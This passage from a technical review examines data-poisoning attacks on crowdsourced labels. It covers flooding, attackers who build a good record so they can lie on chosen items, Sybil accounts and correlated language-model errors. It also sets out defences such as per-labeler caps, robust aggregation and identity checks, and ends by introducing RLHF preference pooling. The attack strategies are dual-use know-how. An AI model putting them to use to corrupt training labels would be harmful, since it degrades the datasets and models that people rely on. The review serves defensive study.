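*Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (Berti-Equille, 2026) tested 13 question-answering systems built on five language models. On 160 multiple-choice exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, majority vote was right 62.4% of the time. Classical reliability estimators did worse because they overestimated the reliability of a group of weak systems that shared a language model and agreed with one another.

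Knowing who gave each answer still helped once some correct answers were available. With 20 labeled questions, Berti-Equille could pick a single system that beat every aggregation method tested on three of four benchmarks. An accuracy estimate from 20 questions has a standard error of about ten points, but the systems' accuracies on MMLU ranged from 43% to 83%, so a good one was easy to find. The accuracies of CIFAR-10N's labelers have a standard deviation of only six points, so the same test would often pick a labeler who scored well by chance.

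## Experiments with adversarial labels

Those benchmarks contain no known attackers. To test how hostile labelers affect pooled learners, Dawson and Polikar simulated projects in which each image has one label and hostile labelers lie about every image they label. Three well-known methods for noisy labels failed as the hostile labels increased. A labeler-aware method withstood an attacker who supplied 84% of all labels, although a simple limit on the number of labels per labeler might have worked about as well.

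### Neural networks as labelers

The images come from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. Dawson and Polikar simulated each labeler with a neural network. They trained each network on its own set of correctly labeled images, and the network then labeled a separate set of images that no other labeler received.

An honest labeler submits its network's top prediction for the digit, and a hostile one submits the second most likely digit. On MNIST, the networks' top prediction is wrong about 7.6% of the time. The second prediction can be right only in those cases, so at least 92% of hostile labels are wrong.

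In the data flooding attack, a single hostile labeler submits more and more labels while the honest labelers' contributions stay the same. In the attack with multiple adversaries, every labeler submits the same number of labels and the number of hostile labelers rises.

| | MNIST | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Labelers | 10 | 5 |
| Correctly labeled images used to train each labeler | 200 | 20,000 |
| Error rate of honest labelers | about 7.6% | about 9% |
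| Flooding: labels from each honest labeler | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Flooding: labels from the hostile labeler | 0 to 49,000 | 0 to 424,000 |
| Multiple adversaries: labels from each labeler | 5,800 | 100,000 |
| Multiple adversaries: number of hostile labelers | 0 to 9 | 0 to 4 |

At full strength, the flooding attacker supplies 84% of the labels on both datasets.

### One vote per labeler on every image

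With one label per image, there are no votes to count. Dawson and Polikar get round this by predicting the missing labels. Their method has three stages:

1. Train a separate model to imitate each labeler. The model learns from that labeler's own labels and also uses everyone else's images, without their labels. This is semi-supervised learning.
2. Use each model to predict how its labeler would have labeled all the other images. Every image then has one real label and a predicted label for each of the other labelers. Combine these into a single label.
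3. Train the final classifier on the combined labels, using a method designed for noisy labels.

The first stage trains a separate model to imitate each labeler, so hostile labels can spoil only the model of the labeler who gave them, whereas with pooling they affect the single model trained on everyone's labels. The first stage doesn't correct labelers' mistakes, and a model that imitates a hostile labeler well is wrong about as often as the labeler.

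For the second stage, they use OpinionRank, their own earlier aggregation method, which doesn't assume a particular model of how labelers err. They advise against expectation-maximisation here because most of the labels come from imitations and don't fit its statistical model.

The second stage also gives each labeler one answer per image, however many labels they submitted. An attacker with 49,000 labels has one vote in ten, the same as an honest labeler with 1,000. If each of the nine honest models is right on 90% of images and their errors are independent, the correct digit gets at least six of the ten equally weighted votes on 99% of images. The method could therefore defeat flooding without estimating anyone's reliability.

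### Three ways to clean a pool

Dawson and Polikar compared their method with DivideMix, SEAL and PLC, which learn from the pooled labels. All three use a network's own predictions to decide which labels to treat as correct.

*DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020) uses the fact that neural networks tend to learn simple, common patterns before they memorise exceptions. A wrong label is usually an exception, so its loss is high early in training. The method trains briefly on all the labels, then fits two bell curves to the losses, one for low values and one for high. It treats a label as clean if it probably belongs to the low group. Otherwise it keeps the image but replaces the label with a predicted one. It trains two networks side by side, and each sorts the labels for the other to avoid reinforcing its own errors.

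DivideMix works well against random errors. On CIFAR-10, with 80% of the labels replaced at random, it was 92.9% accurate at the end of training, compared with 26.1% for ordinary training.

SEAL, from *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption* (2020), averages the network's predictions for each image over all of training. It then trains a new network on these averages instead of the original labels, and can repeat this several times.

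*Learning with Feature-Dependent Label Noise* (Zhang, Zheng et al., 2021) introduces progressive label correction (PLC), which changes a label when the network confidently predicts a different class. PLC starts with a high confidence threshold and gradually lowers it.

### Why flooding defeats them

As the flooding attacker submitted more labels, all three pooled methods failed on both datasets, while the labeler-aware method stayed accurate throughout. Dawson and Polikar ask readers to focus on these trends rather than exact scores, because they mostly used each method's recommended settings, since a project under attack would have no clean data for tuning them.

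To see what goes wrong, take 580 images of fours written in a similar way. Honest labelers have labeled 90 of them, all as 4, and the attacker has labeled the other 490, all as 9. These are the proportions at the height of the MNIST attack. A network that fits this mixture gives the digit 9 a probability of about 84% and the digit 4 about 16%. With the usual loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the label, the two groups look like this:

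| Label | Number | Loss | What DivideMix does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (false) | 490 | 0.17 | keeps it as clean |
| 4 (correct) | 90 | 1.86 | discards it and fills in the prediction, 9 |

DivideMix therefore favors the attacker's labels when it cleans the data. A low loss means only that a label fits the pattern in the pooled data, and here the attacker sets that pattern. SEAL would replace the honest labels with averages that mostly favor 9, and PLC would change them to 9 once its threshold was low enough.

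Li and colleagues had already noticed a milder version of the problem. In one of their tests, wrong labels always named a similar class, such as "horse" for a deer. The network learned these errors so quickly that nearly all labels had a loss close to zero, and the method could no longer separate wrong labels from correct ones. They added a penalty for overconfident predictions, which helped. With 40% of labels corrupted this way, DivideMix ended training at 92.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They did not test higher rates because, in theory, some classes become indistinguishable once such errors exceed 50%.

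It may seem surprising that a method can survive 80% random errors but not 60% consistent ones. The reason is that random errors spread over many classes. With ten digits, the fours would receive these labels:

| How 80% of the labels go wrong | Labels saying 4 | Labels giving the most common wrong digit |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced by a random digit, which may be 4 again | 28% | 8% |
| Replaced by 9 every time | 20% | 80% |

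*Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (2025) states that a family of noise-tolerant loss functions can handle evenly spread label errors at any rate below 1 − 1/K, where K is the number of classes. This limit is 90% for classifying the ten digits. If the errors favor particular classes, the limit is 50%.

The flooding attacker in these experiments is a single network, so it tends to make the same substitution on similar images. If it had picked wrong digits at random, each of the nine wrong digits would have received about 54 of the 490 false labels in the example, and the 90 correct labels would still have been the largest group.

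The proof behind PLC does not cover this attack. Zhang and colleagues allow any amount of error on ambiguous items, but they require the error rate to fall to zero as items become clear-cut. Hostile labelers mislabel even the clearest images, so a pool with only 10% hostile labels breaks this condition. PLC might still work well on such a pool in practice.

DivideMix also serves as the third stage of the labeler-aware method. Without that stage, the combined labels were robust to the attacker, but the honest labelers' mistakes still lowered accuracy. Adding DivideMix dealt with those mistakes. DivideMix fails on the raw pool but works after the vote because the remaining errors are mostly exceptions to an otherwise correct pattern.

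### What a cap would have done

The flooding attacker controls 84% of the labels but is only one labeler in ten on MNIST and one in five on SVHN. A project could limit each labeler to the number of labels an honest labeler supplied.

| | Honest labels | Hostile labels | Hostile share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, no cap | 9,000 | 49,000 | 84% |
| MNIST, cap of 1,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| SVHN, no cap | 80,000 | 424,000 | 84% |
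| SVHN, cap of 20,000 | 80,000 | 20,000 | 20% |

The cap removes no honest labels here. About 17% of the remaining MNIST labels and about 27% of the remaining SVHN labels would be wrong, including the honest labelers' mistakes. DivideMix coped with 40% consistent errors on CIFAR-10, a harder dataset than MNIST, so it would probably cope with these. It could also use the attacker's other 48,000 MNIST images without their labels, since it already trains on images whose labels it has discarded.

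Dawson and Polikar did not test a cap or equal weighting, so their flooding experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from modelling the labelers and how much from giving them equal influence. Both require a record of who supplied each label, so the experiment is still strong evidence for keeping that record, but weaker evidence that a project needs ten extra neural networks to use it.

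They also didn't compare their method with any other labeler-aware method. Some of those would probably fail under flooding. For example, Khetan and colleagues' method first judges labelers against a classifier trained on the whole pool. Under flooding, that classifier would learn the attacker's answers, so the honest labelers would look unreliable. A learner that models reliability may therefore need a cap first.

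The cap is unusually easy to choose in this simulation. The honest labelers all provide the same number of labels, so an attacker who provides 49 times as many is easy to spot.

### Several hostile labelers

When every labeler supplies the same number of labels, a cap changes nothing. The attack with multiple adversaries is therefore a better test of what the labeler-aware method adds. Dawson and Polikar found that it withstood a larger share of hostile labelers than the pooled methods, but it also failed when too many were hostile.

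The vote can explain much of this advantage. With three hostile labelers out of ten, about a third of the pooled MNIST labels are wrong. If the predicted labels are as accurate as the real ones and honest labelers err independently, a plain vote gives the correct digit at least six of the ten votes on about 91% of images, which is enough to win whatever the hostile labelers answer. The vote would therefore cut the share of wrong labels to at most about 9% before the final training stage begins.

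This gain comes from redundancy, which the method creates by predicting labels that nobody gave. The experiments combine these predictions only with OpinionRank, so it isn't clear whether a plain majority vote would have done as well.

The vote is still vulnerable to hostile labelers who agree on a wrong digit. In the simulation, hostile labelers choose their answers independently, so they often disagree. Dawson and Polikar show the answers of three hostile labelers on 20 example images. Two of the three chose the same wrong digit on ten of the images, but all three never agreed. Attackers could easily coordinate, for example by always adding one to the correct digit, and the method would then probably fail at a smaller share of hostile labelers than in the experiments.

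The experiments can't locate the breaking point precisely, because each additional hostile labeler raises the hostile share by 10 percentage points on MNIST and 20 on SVHN.

### How far the simulation resembles a real project

Every labeler in these experiments is a neural network. The honest ones learned from separate random samples, so their mistakes vary more than those of people who share a misconception or misread the same instruction. The hostile ones give false labels at every opportunity. Neither experiment includes attackers that adapt to the defence.

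The design also limits the choice of datasets, because each simulated labeler must be trained on clean images that no other labeler uses. On MNIST, 200 images are enough to train a fairly accurate labeler. Dawson and Polikar also tried CIFAR-10, but training the labelers to about 90% accuracy left too few images to train a classifier. They left out two large collections of web images, Clothing1M and WebVision, because these don't identify individual labelers and contain an unknown number of wrong labels. Since the attack defeats the pooled methods even on easy digits, they may well fail on harder data too. The labeler-aware method's success is harder to generalise, because it depends on how well a model can imitate each labeler.

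Modeling each labeler separately would be difficult in many crowds. CIFAR-10N had 747 labelers, who each gave about 200 labels on images much more varied than handwritten digits. The method could train the 747 models in parallel, but a model trained on so few labels may fail to reproduce either the labeler's skill or their dishonesty.

The imitation also depends on random assignment, because the first stage assumes that all labelers receive the same kind of images. If hostile labelers could choose their images, a model trained on their answers would have to extrapolate to kinds of images they had not labeled.

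### When weighting helps the liars

Burke and Klein (2021), in *Confident in the Crowd*, also simulated hostile labelers, in a project that collects several labels per item. The questions were yes-or-no, and the pool had 40 ordinary labelers, five experts and up to 40 hostile labelers. On average, ordinary labelers were right 60% of the time, experts 85% and hostile labelers 15%. Only a random selection of the pool was available for each question.

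They compared five ways of combining the answers. One is a plain majority vote. A second weights each vote by how often the labeler has agreed with the consensus so far. The other three use Bayes' rule, as in the log-odds weights described earlier, but differ in how quickly they revise their estimates of a labeler's accuracy.

Two of the probabilistic methods kept their accuracy until about 35% of the pool was hostile. The weighted vote did worst, falling below the plain majority vote when about 30% of the pool was hostile. In a different test with 35 labelers, the weighted vote had been more accurate than the majority vote, at 78% against 71%.

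The weighted vote seems to fail at that point because the average accuracy of the pool drops just below one half when 17 of the 62 labelers, or 27%, are hostile. Beyond that, the weighted vote treats the hostile labelers as the reliable group, as expectation-maximisation did in the earlier example. It raises their weights, which makes the next consensus even worse. A plain majority vote makes the same initial mistake but doesn't amplify it.

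Unlike log-odds weights, these weights are also never negative. If the method correctly estimates that a labeler is right 15% of the time, it gives the labeler's vote a weight of 0.15, so the vote still adds support for a false label. Weighting labelers by measured accuracy loses most of the benefit of reliability estimates when some labelers lie.

The probabilistic methods also had access to known experts, which the voting methods lacked. They collect labels one at a time until they reach a chosen level of confidence, and use the experts if the ordinary labels aren't enough. An expert's label costs five times as much as an ordinary one. The figure of 35% therefore partly reflects access to people the project already trusted, which is separate from how well the methods estimate reliability.

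It isn't a safe limit either, because Burke and Klein report that the probabilistic methods' results varied much more from run to run as the number of attackers grew. A real project labels its data only once, so it could get a bad run even if the average still looks good. Hostile labelers also never made up half the pool in this test, reaching at most 40 of 85 (47%).

### Later experiments

Nobody seems to have published a replication of the experiments with simulated digit labelers. Rowan University's repository lists the paper by Dawson and Polikar as a preprint. More recent studies have tested related questions, though with simpler attacks.

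Besides replacing some labelers' answers with random ones, Wullschleger and colleagues corrupted all the labels on some items. In the music and textual entailment data, they picked 10% of the training items and shifted every labeler's answer on each item in the same way, so three labels of jazz might all become blues. They then checked whether classifiers memorised the false labels. Only one labeler-aware method both memorised fewer of them than a classifier trained on majority votes and made better predictions on clean test data. The improvement in its predictions was not statistically significant.

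This form of corruption removes the main evidence a labeler-aware learner uses. The labelers on a corrupted item still agree with one another, and every labeler is affected, so no labeler stands out as unreliable. Attackers could produce the same effect if they supplied all the labels on an item. Random assignment makes that unlikely when each item has several labels, but with one label per item it happens whenever an item is assigned to an attacker.

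Zahn, Beton and Chana (2026), in *ANML*, compared weighting individual training examples with weighting whole contributors. Their attackers flipped labels in datasets of 178 to 32,561 examples. When the false labels were hard to detect one by one, weighting by contributor improved results 1.3 to 5.3 times as much as weighting by example. The advantage grew as the corruption became subtler.

A simple calculation shows why this might happen. Suppose a detector gives each label a suspicion score, and false labels score on average only 0.2 standard deviations higher than correct ones. With the threshold halfway between the two averages, the detector classifies a single label correctly about 54% of the time. Now suppose a contributor's labels are either all false or all correct, and the detector averages the scores of 100 of them. It then classifies the contributor correctly about 84% of the time,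 and with 1,000 labels it is almost always right. A contributor who submits false labels only occasionally would be much harder to detect.

Besides the data itself, the ANML method uses outside scores for each contributor's reputation and for whether anyone has verified their data. Poor scores can do harm. When Zahn and colleagues replaced them with random noise and multiplied them into the weights, the method did up to 85% worse than one that compared only the examples' effects on the model.

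They therefore added safeguards. If the outside scores have little correlation with the evidence from the data, the method ignores them. If every contributor's outside score is above 0.35, the method treats nobody as hostile and gives all examples the same weight. This means it would pool the data in a project where everyone, including attackers, has good credentials.

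## Attackers who look reliable, and labelers who are not independent

Most of the attackers in those experiments lied about every item they labeled, so a labeler-aware learner could detect them from their bad records. A more careful attacker can keep a good record by lying only about the items that matter to the attack. Labeler-aware learning usually assumes that every account belongs to a different person and that labelers make their mistakes independently. Attackers can break both assumptions, and honest labelers can break the second by asking the same language model for answers.

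### What a good record is worth

Suppose an attacker labels 500 yes-or-no items, answering 490 correctly and lying about the other ten. Four honest labelers, each with an accuracy of 0.7, label the same items. The attacker's accuracy is 0.98, which gives a log-odds weight of 3.89. The honest labelers have a weight of 0.85 each, or 3.39 together, so the attacker outvotes them even when all four agree.

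| | Wrong on the ten chosen items | Wrong on the other 490 |
|---|---|---|
| Four honest labelers alone | 22% | 22% |
| Majority vote with the attacker | 35% | 8% |
| Log-odds weights with the attacker | 100% | 0% |

Over all 500 items, the weighted vote is wrong on 2% and the majority vote on about 9%. A project that checked only overall accuracy would choose the weighted vote and accept the attacker's labels on all ten items.

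The attacker's overall accuracy really is 98%, but the learner wrongly treats it as 98% on every item. A longer record won't correct this error, and estimating the weights from the labels makes it slightly worse, because the learner then counts the ten false labels as correct and raises the attacker's estimated accuracy to 1. The bird experts in the earlier example did similar damage to the insect labels by accident, but an attacker can choose which items to mislabel.

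This influence has a price, because the attacker has to do 490 items of honest work to control ten.

### Hostile labelers with high estimated reliability

Miao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Attack under Disguise*, measured how much such an attacker can achieve against the Dawid-Skene model by adding simulated hostile labelers to the labels of three real crowds. Their attacker knows the aggregation method and sees every honest label, but can't choose which items the hostile labelers receive. The attack is optimised to increase both the number of answers that change and the reliability that Dawid-Skene assigns to the hostile labelers.

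In one dataset, 64 people judged whether the smiles in 2,134 photographs were genuine, with about eight labels per photograph. When 27% of the labelers were hostile, nearly half of the final answers changed. Hostile labelers who always contradicted the honest ones, or who answered at random, had little effect. Others disguised themselves as reliable, and in a test with 5% hostile labelers, Dawid-Skene rated them highly compared with the honest ones.

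Just two hostile labelers, giving 250 labels each, changed more than 10% of the answers on the smiles (over 213 answers). The honest labelers gave 277 labels each on average, so a cap on labels per person would not have affected this attack.

Redundant labels helped much more. On tweets with 20 honest labels each, the attack changed at most about 2% of the answers, even when 27% of the labelers were hostile. This protection doesn't require modelling individual labelers, but 20 labels per item cost 20 times as much as one.

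Miao and colleagues counted changed answers, but some of the changes may have corrected mistakes, so the true damage could be smaller than these figures.

### Voting and reliability models under the same attacks

Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks*, counted correct answers instead. They compared eight aggregation methods on simulated crowds and on the product pairs and tweets from the earlier benchmark. They added hostile labelers, up to 60% of the crowd.

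The methods include majority vote, Dawid-Skene, and BCC, which, like Dawid-Skene, estimates confusion matrices. LAA-S is a neural network that combines all the answers on an item into one label without scoring each labeler. MV-Soft is a form of voting that penalises labelers who often disagree with most others.

| Attack | What the attackers know | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lie about every item | Only their own items | Dawid-Skene and LAA-S held up best |
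| Lie only about a chosen 20% of the products or 10% of the tweets | Only their own items | On the chosen items, Dawid-Skene and BCC lost the most accuracy, LAA-S and MV-Soft the least |
| Optimised to change as many answers as possible | The aggregation method and everyone's answers | All methods lost accuracy quickly, with a slight advantage for LAA-S |

When attackers lied about everything, majority vote lost accuracy almost in proportion to their number. Dawid-Skene's accuracy held up at first, then fell to zero once the attackers' share passed 40 to 50%. Expectation-maximisation failed in much the same way when it treated the liars as the reliable group.

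When the attackers lied only about chosen items, the overall accuracy of the answers rose as more attackers joined, because they answered everything else correctly. Dawid-Skene kept a high overall accuracy but did worst on the items under attack, as in the example with ten chosen items. This reverses the ranking from the cruder attack. There is good reason to use Dawid-Skene to guard against careless or clumsy labelers, but not against someone with a particular target.

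Tahmasebian and colleagues also varied how often the attackers told the truth. For majority vote, every honest answer from an attacker improved the result. Methods that estimate reliability did worst when the attackers told the truth some of the time, and recovered when the attackers told it more often. Mixing in honest answers therefore helps attackers only against methods that give more weight to labelers who seem reliable.

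The optimised attack reduced accuracy to zero with far fewer hostile labelers than the crude attack. Tahmasebian and colleagues doubt it is a realistic threat, because the attackers need to know the aggregation method and everyone else's answers.

### When the labels are numbers

Reliability weights are also common when labelers give scores instead of choosing a class. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, attacked CRH, which takes a weighted average of the scores on each item. CRH alternates between updating the averages and updating the weights, giving more weight to labelers whose scores are closer to the averages.

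In one dataset, 38 people scored the emotion in 700 short texts on a scale from −100 to 100, with ten scores per text. Fang and colleagues added four hostile labelers, about 10% of the crowd, and attacked 60 of the texts. The attackers knew every honest score and had to stay within the range of the honest scores on each text. They report an average estimation error of 93.69.

That figure is the average squared difference between a text's estimated score before and after the attack. Its square root is about 9.7, so the attack typically moved the estimate by about ten points out of 200. The figure doesn't measure how far the estimates were from the true scores.

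A shift of 9.7 points is still large for so few accounts. With no attack, plain averaging had a typical error of 12 points on similar data. Under the paper's rules, each attacked text received one hostile score alongside the ten honest ones. If all scores had equal weight, the hostile score would have to be about 107 points from the honest average to move the result by 9.7. The attackers needed a smaller gap because CRH gave their scores extra weight. In a test with 20% hostile labelers, the hostile labelers had higher weights than the honest ones.

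### Attackers who don't know the method

Keeping the aggregation method secret gives little protection. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing*, planned attacks against one method and tested them on others. Their attackers saw all the honest labels and could choose which items to label. In each of four datasets, five hostile labelers each labeled half the items.

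The table gives the share of previously correct answers that became wrong. Each figure is an average over eight aggregation methods and two versions of the attack, one planned against Dawid-Skene and the other against a simpler model of the same type. The shares of hostile labels follow from the dataset sizes.

| Dataset | Honest labels per item | Hostile share of labelers | Hostile share of labels | Correct answers overturned |
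|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order of events | 10 | 6% | 20% | 26% |
| Textual entailment | 10 | 3% | 20% | 41% |
| Sentiment of tweets | 20 | 6% | 11% | 11% |
| Matching products | 3 | 3% | 45% | 55% |

The averages hide large differences. On the product data, the same two attacks overturned between 1% and 95% of the correct answers, depending on the aggregation method.

Attackers do much of this damage by flooding the data with labels, as well as by disguising themselves. On the product data, each attacker gave over 4,000 labels, while honest labelers gave 142 on average. Capping each labeler at 142 labels would reduce the attackers' share of the labels from 45% to about 3%.

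Access to the honest labels seems to matter more than knowing the method. When the attackers could see the honest labels on only 30% of the items, they overturned fewer than 2% of the correct answers in every dataset. They also gave fewer labels in that test, which explains part of the drop. A project can make such attacks harder by hiding each labeler's labels from the others until the work is finished.

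Known-answer items did not reliably expose the attackers. With ten such items per labeler, the hostile labelers in the four datasets scored 75%, 74%, 87% and 91% on average, and the honest ones scored 84%, 84%, 80% and 79%. Chen and colleagues conclude that hostile labelers look more able than honest ones, although the hostile labelers scored higher in only two of the four datasets. Even the lower scores would be hard to act on, because an honest labeler with an accuracy of 84% gets seven or fewer out of ten about one time in five.

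### One person with many accounts

A cap limits each account, so an attacker can get around it by opening more accounts. In the earlier flooding attack on handwritten digits, a cap of 1,000 labels per account would have cut the hostile share from 84% to 10%. If the attacker, who is one of ten people, spreads the same 49,000 labels over 49 accounts, no account exceeds the cap. The hostile share is then 84% again, because the attacker controls 49 of the 58 accounts.

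Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. It defeats any guarantee that depends on an honest majority, because the learner counts accounts rather than people. For example, the filter that compares sources in pairs would keep the 49 accounts that resemble one another and reject the nine honest ones. Tahmasebian (2021), in *Robust Crowdsourcing and Federated Learning under Poisoning Attacks*, describes crowdsourcing as an easy target for anyone who can assemble many users to create an appearance of support.

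The corrupted share α then depends on what an account costs. With H honest accounts, a budget B and a cost c for each false account, the attacker can open B/c accounts, and

α = (B/c) / (H + B/c)

Suppose that a project has 1,000 honest labelers and the attacker has $1,000 to spend.

| Cost of a false account | False accounts | Corrupted share α |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 10,000 | 91% |
| $1 | 1,000 | 50% |
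| $10 | 100 | 9% |
| $100 | 10 | 1% |

Making accounts more expensive to open doesn't prevent the attack, but it can restore an honest majority, and a larger honest crowd makes a majority more expensive to buy. Keeping α below one half isn't enough against disguised attackers, though, since Miao and colleagues changed a tenth of the answers on the smiles with 3% of the labelers. Wages also offset the attacker's costs, so the project pays for the attack if an account earns more from labeling than it costs to open.

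Identity checks make it harder for one attacker to run many accounts, because they tie each account to a person. If they work perfectly, α is the share of people who are hostile, which is what the honest-majority assumption was meant to describe. They can't stop an attacker from bribing honest labelers or taking over their accounts with stolen credentials, which Fang and colleagues mention among the possible ways to compromise them.

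A long record of good work also makes an account harder to fake, because the attacker has to earn the record separately for each account. Ma and Olshevsky (2020) note in *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* that labelers without such a record typically charge less on platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. A project that hires them to save money is also using the kind of account that is easiest to fake.

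### Labelers who copy one another

False accounts cause a further problem if their answers match, because agreement rates reveal accuracy only when labelers err independently.

Suppose that A and B are two accounts run by one person, who is right on 60% of yes-or-no items and submits the same answers from both. C works alone and is right on 90%. A and B agree on every item, and each agrees with C on 58%. The agreement formula from earlier then gives these estimates:

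| | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.58 |

Because A and B always agree, the formula estimates that both are always right, and it then estimates C's accuracy from how often C agrees with them. With equal voting, A and B would still have outvoted C, but C would not have been rated barely better than a guesser. Copies have less effect on the estimates when there are more independent labelers.

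Collusion between real people has the same effect. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016) gives the example of students who grade one another's work in online courses and might agree to inflate the grades. It adds that known-answer items may not solve this and don't suit open-ended tasks such as translation, where several answers are equally good.

Honest labelers can resemble colluders if they consult the same language model. Suppose three of five labelers submit one model's answers, which are right 85% of the time, while the other two work alone and are right 80% of the time. The three always form a majority, so the vote is wrong whenever the model is.

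| How the project counts the answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Five votes, three of them from the same model | 15% |
| Three votes, with the model's answer counted once | 9% |
| Five votes, if all five really were independent | 4% |

A reliability model that assumes labelers are independent doesn't help here, because it gives the most weight to the three labelers who always agree. Counting their shared answer once is better, but the project needs a record of who gave each label to find labelers who always agree.

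### Language models that make the same mistakes

Asking labelers to use different models may not solve the problem, because models often fail on the same items. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions in two large public collections. For every pair of models, they counted how often the two picked the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

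| Collection | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed with each other more than other models did. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for the company. A project that replaces weak models with strong ones may therefore get fewer errors in total but lose some of the benefit of using several models.

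*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a similar pattern in forecasting. Over 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means perfectly aligned. The paper cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If n forecasters have errors of equal size and every pair has correlation ρ, averaging them reduces the variance of the error as much as averaging

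n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. For three models with ρ = 0.77, this comes to about 1.2. Adding more models with the same correlation could never raise it above 1.3, whereas people with a correlation of 0.2 could reach 5.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell from the vote which model that was.

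These measurements are of models answering alone. People who consult a model may notice some of its mistakes, so their labels could be less alike than the models' answers. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, they overrated the models that were less accurate than the one supplying the answers, because mistakes the models shared were marked correct. A project that uses a language model to write the answers to its test items could likewise overrate labelers who use a similar model.

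### Defences and what they guarantee

Fang and colleagues propose two defences for numerical scores. The first sorts the scores on an item, divides them into a few groups, takes a weighted average within each group and uses the median of those averages. Extreme scores end up in the outer groups, where they have little effect on the median. The people running a project can use this defence without knowing whether anyone is attacking.

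The second defence removes the labelers whose absence would change the estimates most. It reduced the damage further, but it requires the project to know that an attack is under way and how many labelers are hostile, and few projects would know either. If nobody is hostile, the method could remove honest labelers because they have unusual opinions.

Neither defence has a proven limit on the damage attackers can do. When 30% of the labelers in a set of temperature forecasts were hostile, the first defence still left an average squared shift of 14.57, or a typical shift of about 3.8 degrees. The tests also used attacks designed for the original methods, so an attacker who planned for the defences might do more damage.

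MV-Soft comes from *Identifying Unreliable and Adversarial Workers in Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks* (Jagabathula, Subramanian and Venkataraman, 2017). It considers only items on which labelers disagree. For each one, a labeler's penalty is one divided by the number of people who gave the same answer, so a lone dissenter gets a penalty of 1 and each of four people who agree gets 1/4. Labelers gain nothing from items on which everyone agrees, which may explain why disguised attackers had less success against this method. MV-Soft did worse than the other methods against attackers who lied about everything. According to Ma and Olshevsky, the work addresses particular kinds of hostile labelers, such as those who always give the same label.

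Kleindessner and Awasthi's *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* (2018) drops that restriction. Ma and Olshevsky say its guarantee holds even if nearly half the labelers are hostile, behave arbitrarily and collude. The guarantee requires every labeler to label all or most of the items, but in the product data the average labeler labeled 1.7% of the items.

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) goes further and suggests that, with K classes, a crowd of M labelers could in principle tolerate M − K² hostile ones. For 100 labelers and yes-or-no questions, that would be 96. This assumes that the honest labelers are better than random and that the attackers can't react to the honest answers. The paper adds that the number depends on what additional information the method uses. The method must need some such information because of the mirror-image problem described earlier, since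 it can't tell from the labels alone whether the 96 or the four are lying.

Ma and Olshevsky's method builds on the agreement formula and handles crowds in which each labeler shares items with only some of the others. For yes-or-no labels, let s = 2p − 1 for a labeler with accuracy p. The product of two honest labelers' s values can then be calculated from how often they agree. Suppose labeler A has an s of 0.8 and three honest partners have values of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8. The products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.64, and dividing each by the partner's value gives a ratio of 0.8 every time. A hostile partner can give its ratio almost any value, so the method discards the F highest and F lowest ratios and averages the rest. The method starts with a guess for every labeler's s and repeats these steps until the values settle.

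F is the largest number of hostile labelers among any labeler's partners. Ma and Olshevsky prove that the method recovers every honest labeler's accuracy if and only if the network of shared items is well enough connected. The exact condition is that, for any two separate groups of labelers, at least one group has a member with 2F + 1 or more partners outside the group. If the project pairs n labelers at random, each pair with the same probability, it needs this probability to be slightly above

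(ln n + 2F ln ln n) / n

With 1,000 labelers and F = 10, the formula gives about 46 partners for each labeler, of whom at most ten may be hostile. The formula is exact only as n grows without limit, so 46 is a rough estimate.

The proof assumes that the agreement rates between honest labelers are known exactly, but a real project has to estimate them from a limited number of shared items. It also assumes that honest labelers err independently. Labelers who rely on the same language model break this assumption, so they count towards F even though they mean no harm.

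Estimating every labeler's accuracy perfectly doesn't stop an attacker with a good record, because the final step is still a vote with log-odds weights. An attacker who is right on 490 of 500 items gets a weight of 3.89.

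## Pooled human feedback in training language models

The methods described so far assume that each item has a correct label and that labelers differ only in how often they give it. Chatbot developers collect another kind of label by showing a labeler two answers to the same request and asking which is better. Two labelers can disagree without either being wrong, because one may want a short answer and the other a thorough one.

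### From comparisons to a reward

Developers use these comparisons in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score r, and then train the language model to write answers with high scores. Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a labeler prefers answer A to answer B:

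P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the labelers' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −ln P(choice) over all comparisons. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, often with a loss based on the same formula.

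The reward model usually receives the request and the answer but not the identity of the labeler who made the comparison. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls this hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's input. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that the standard formula implicitly assumes that all labelers share the same underlying preferences.

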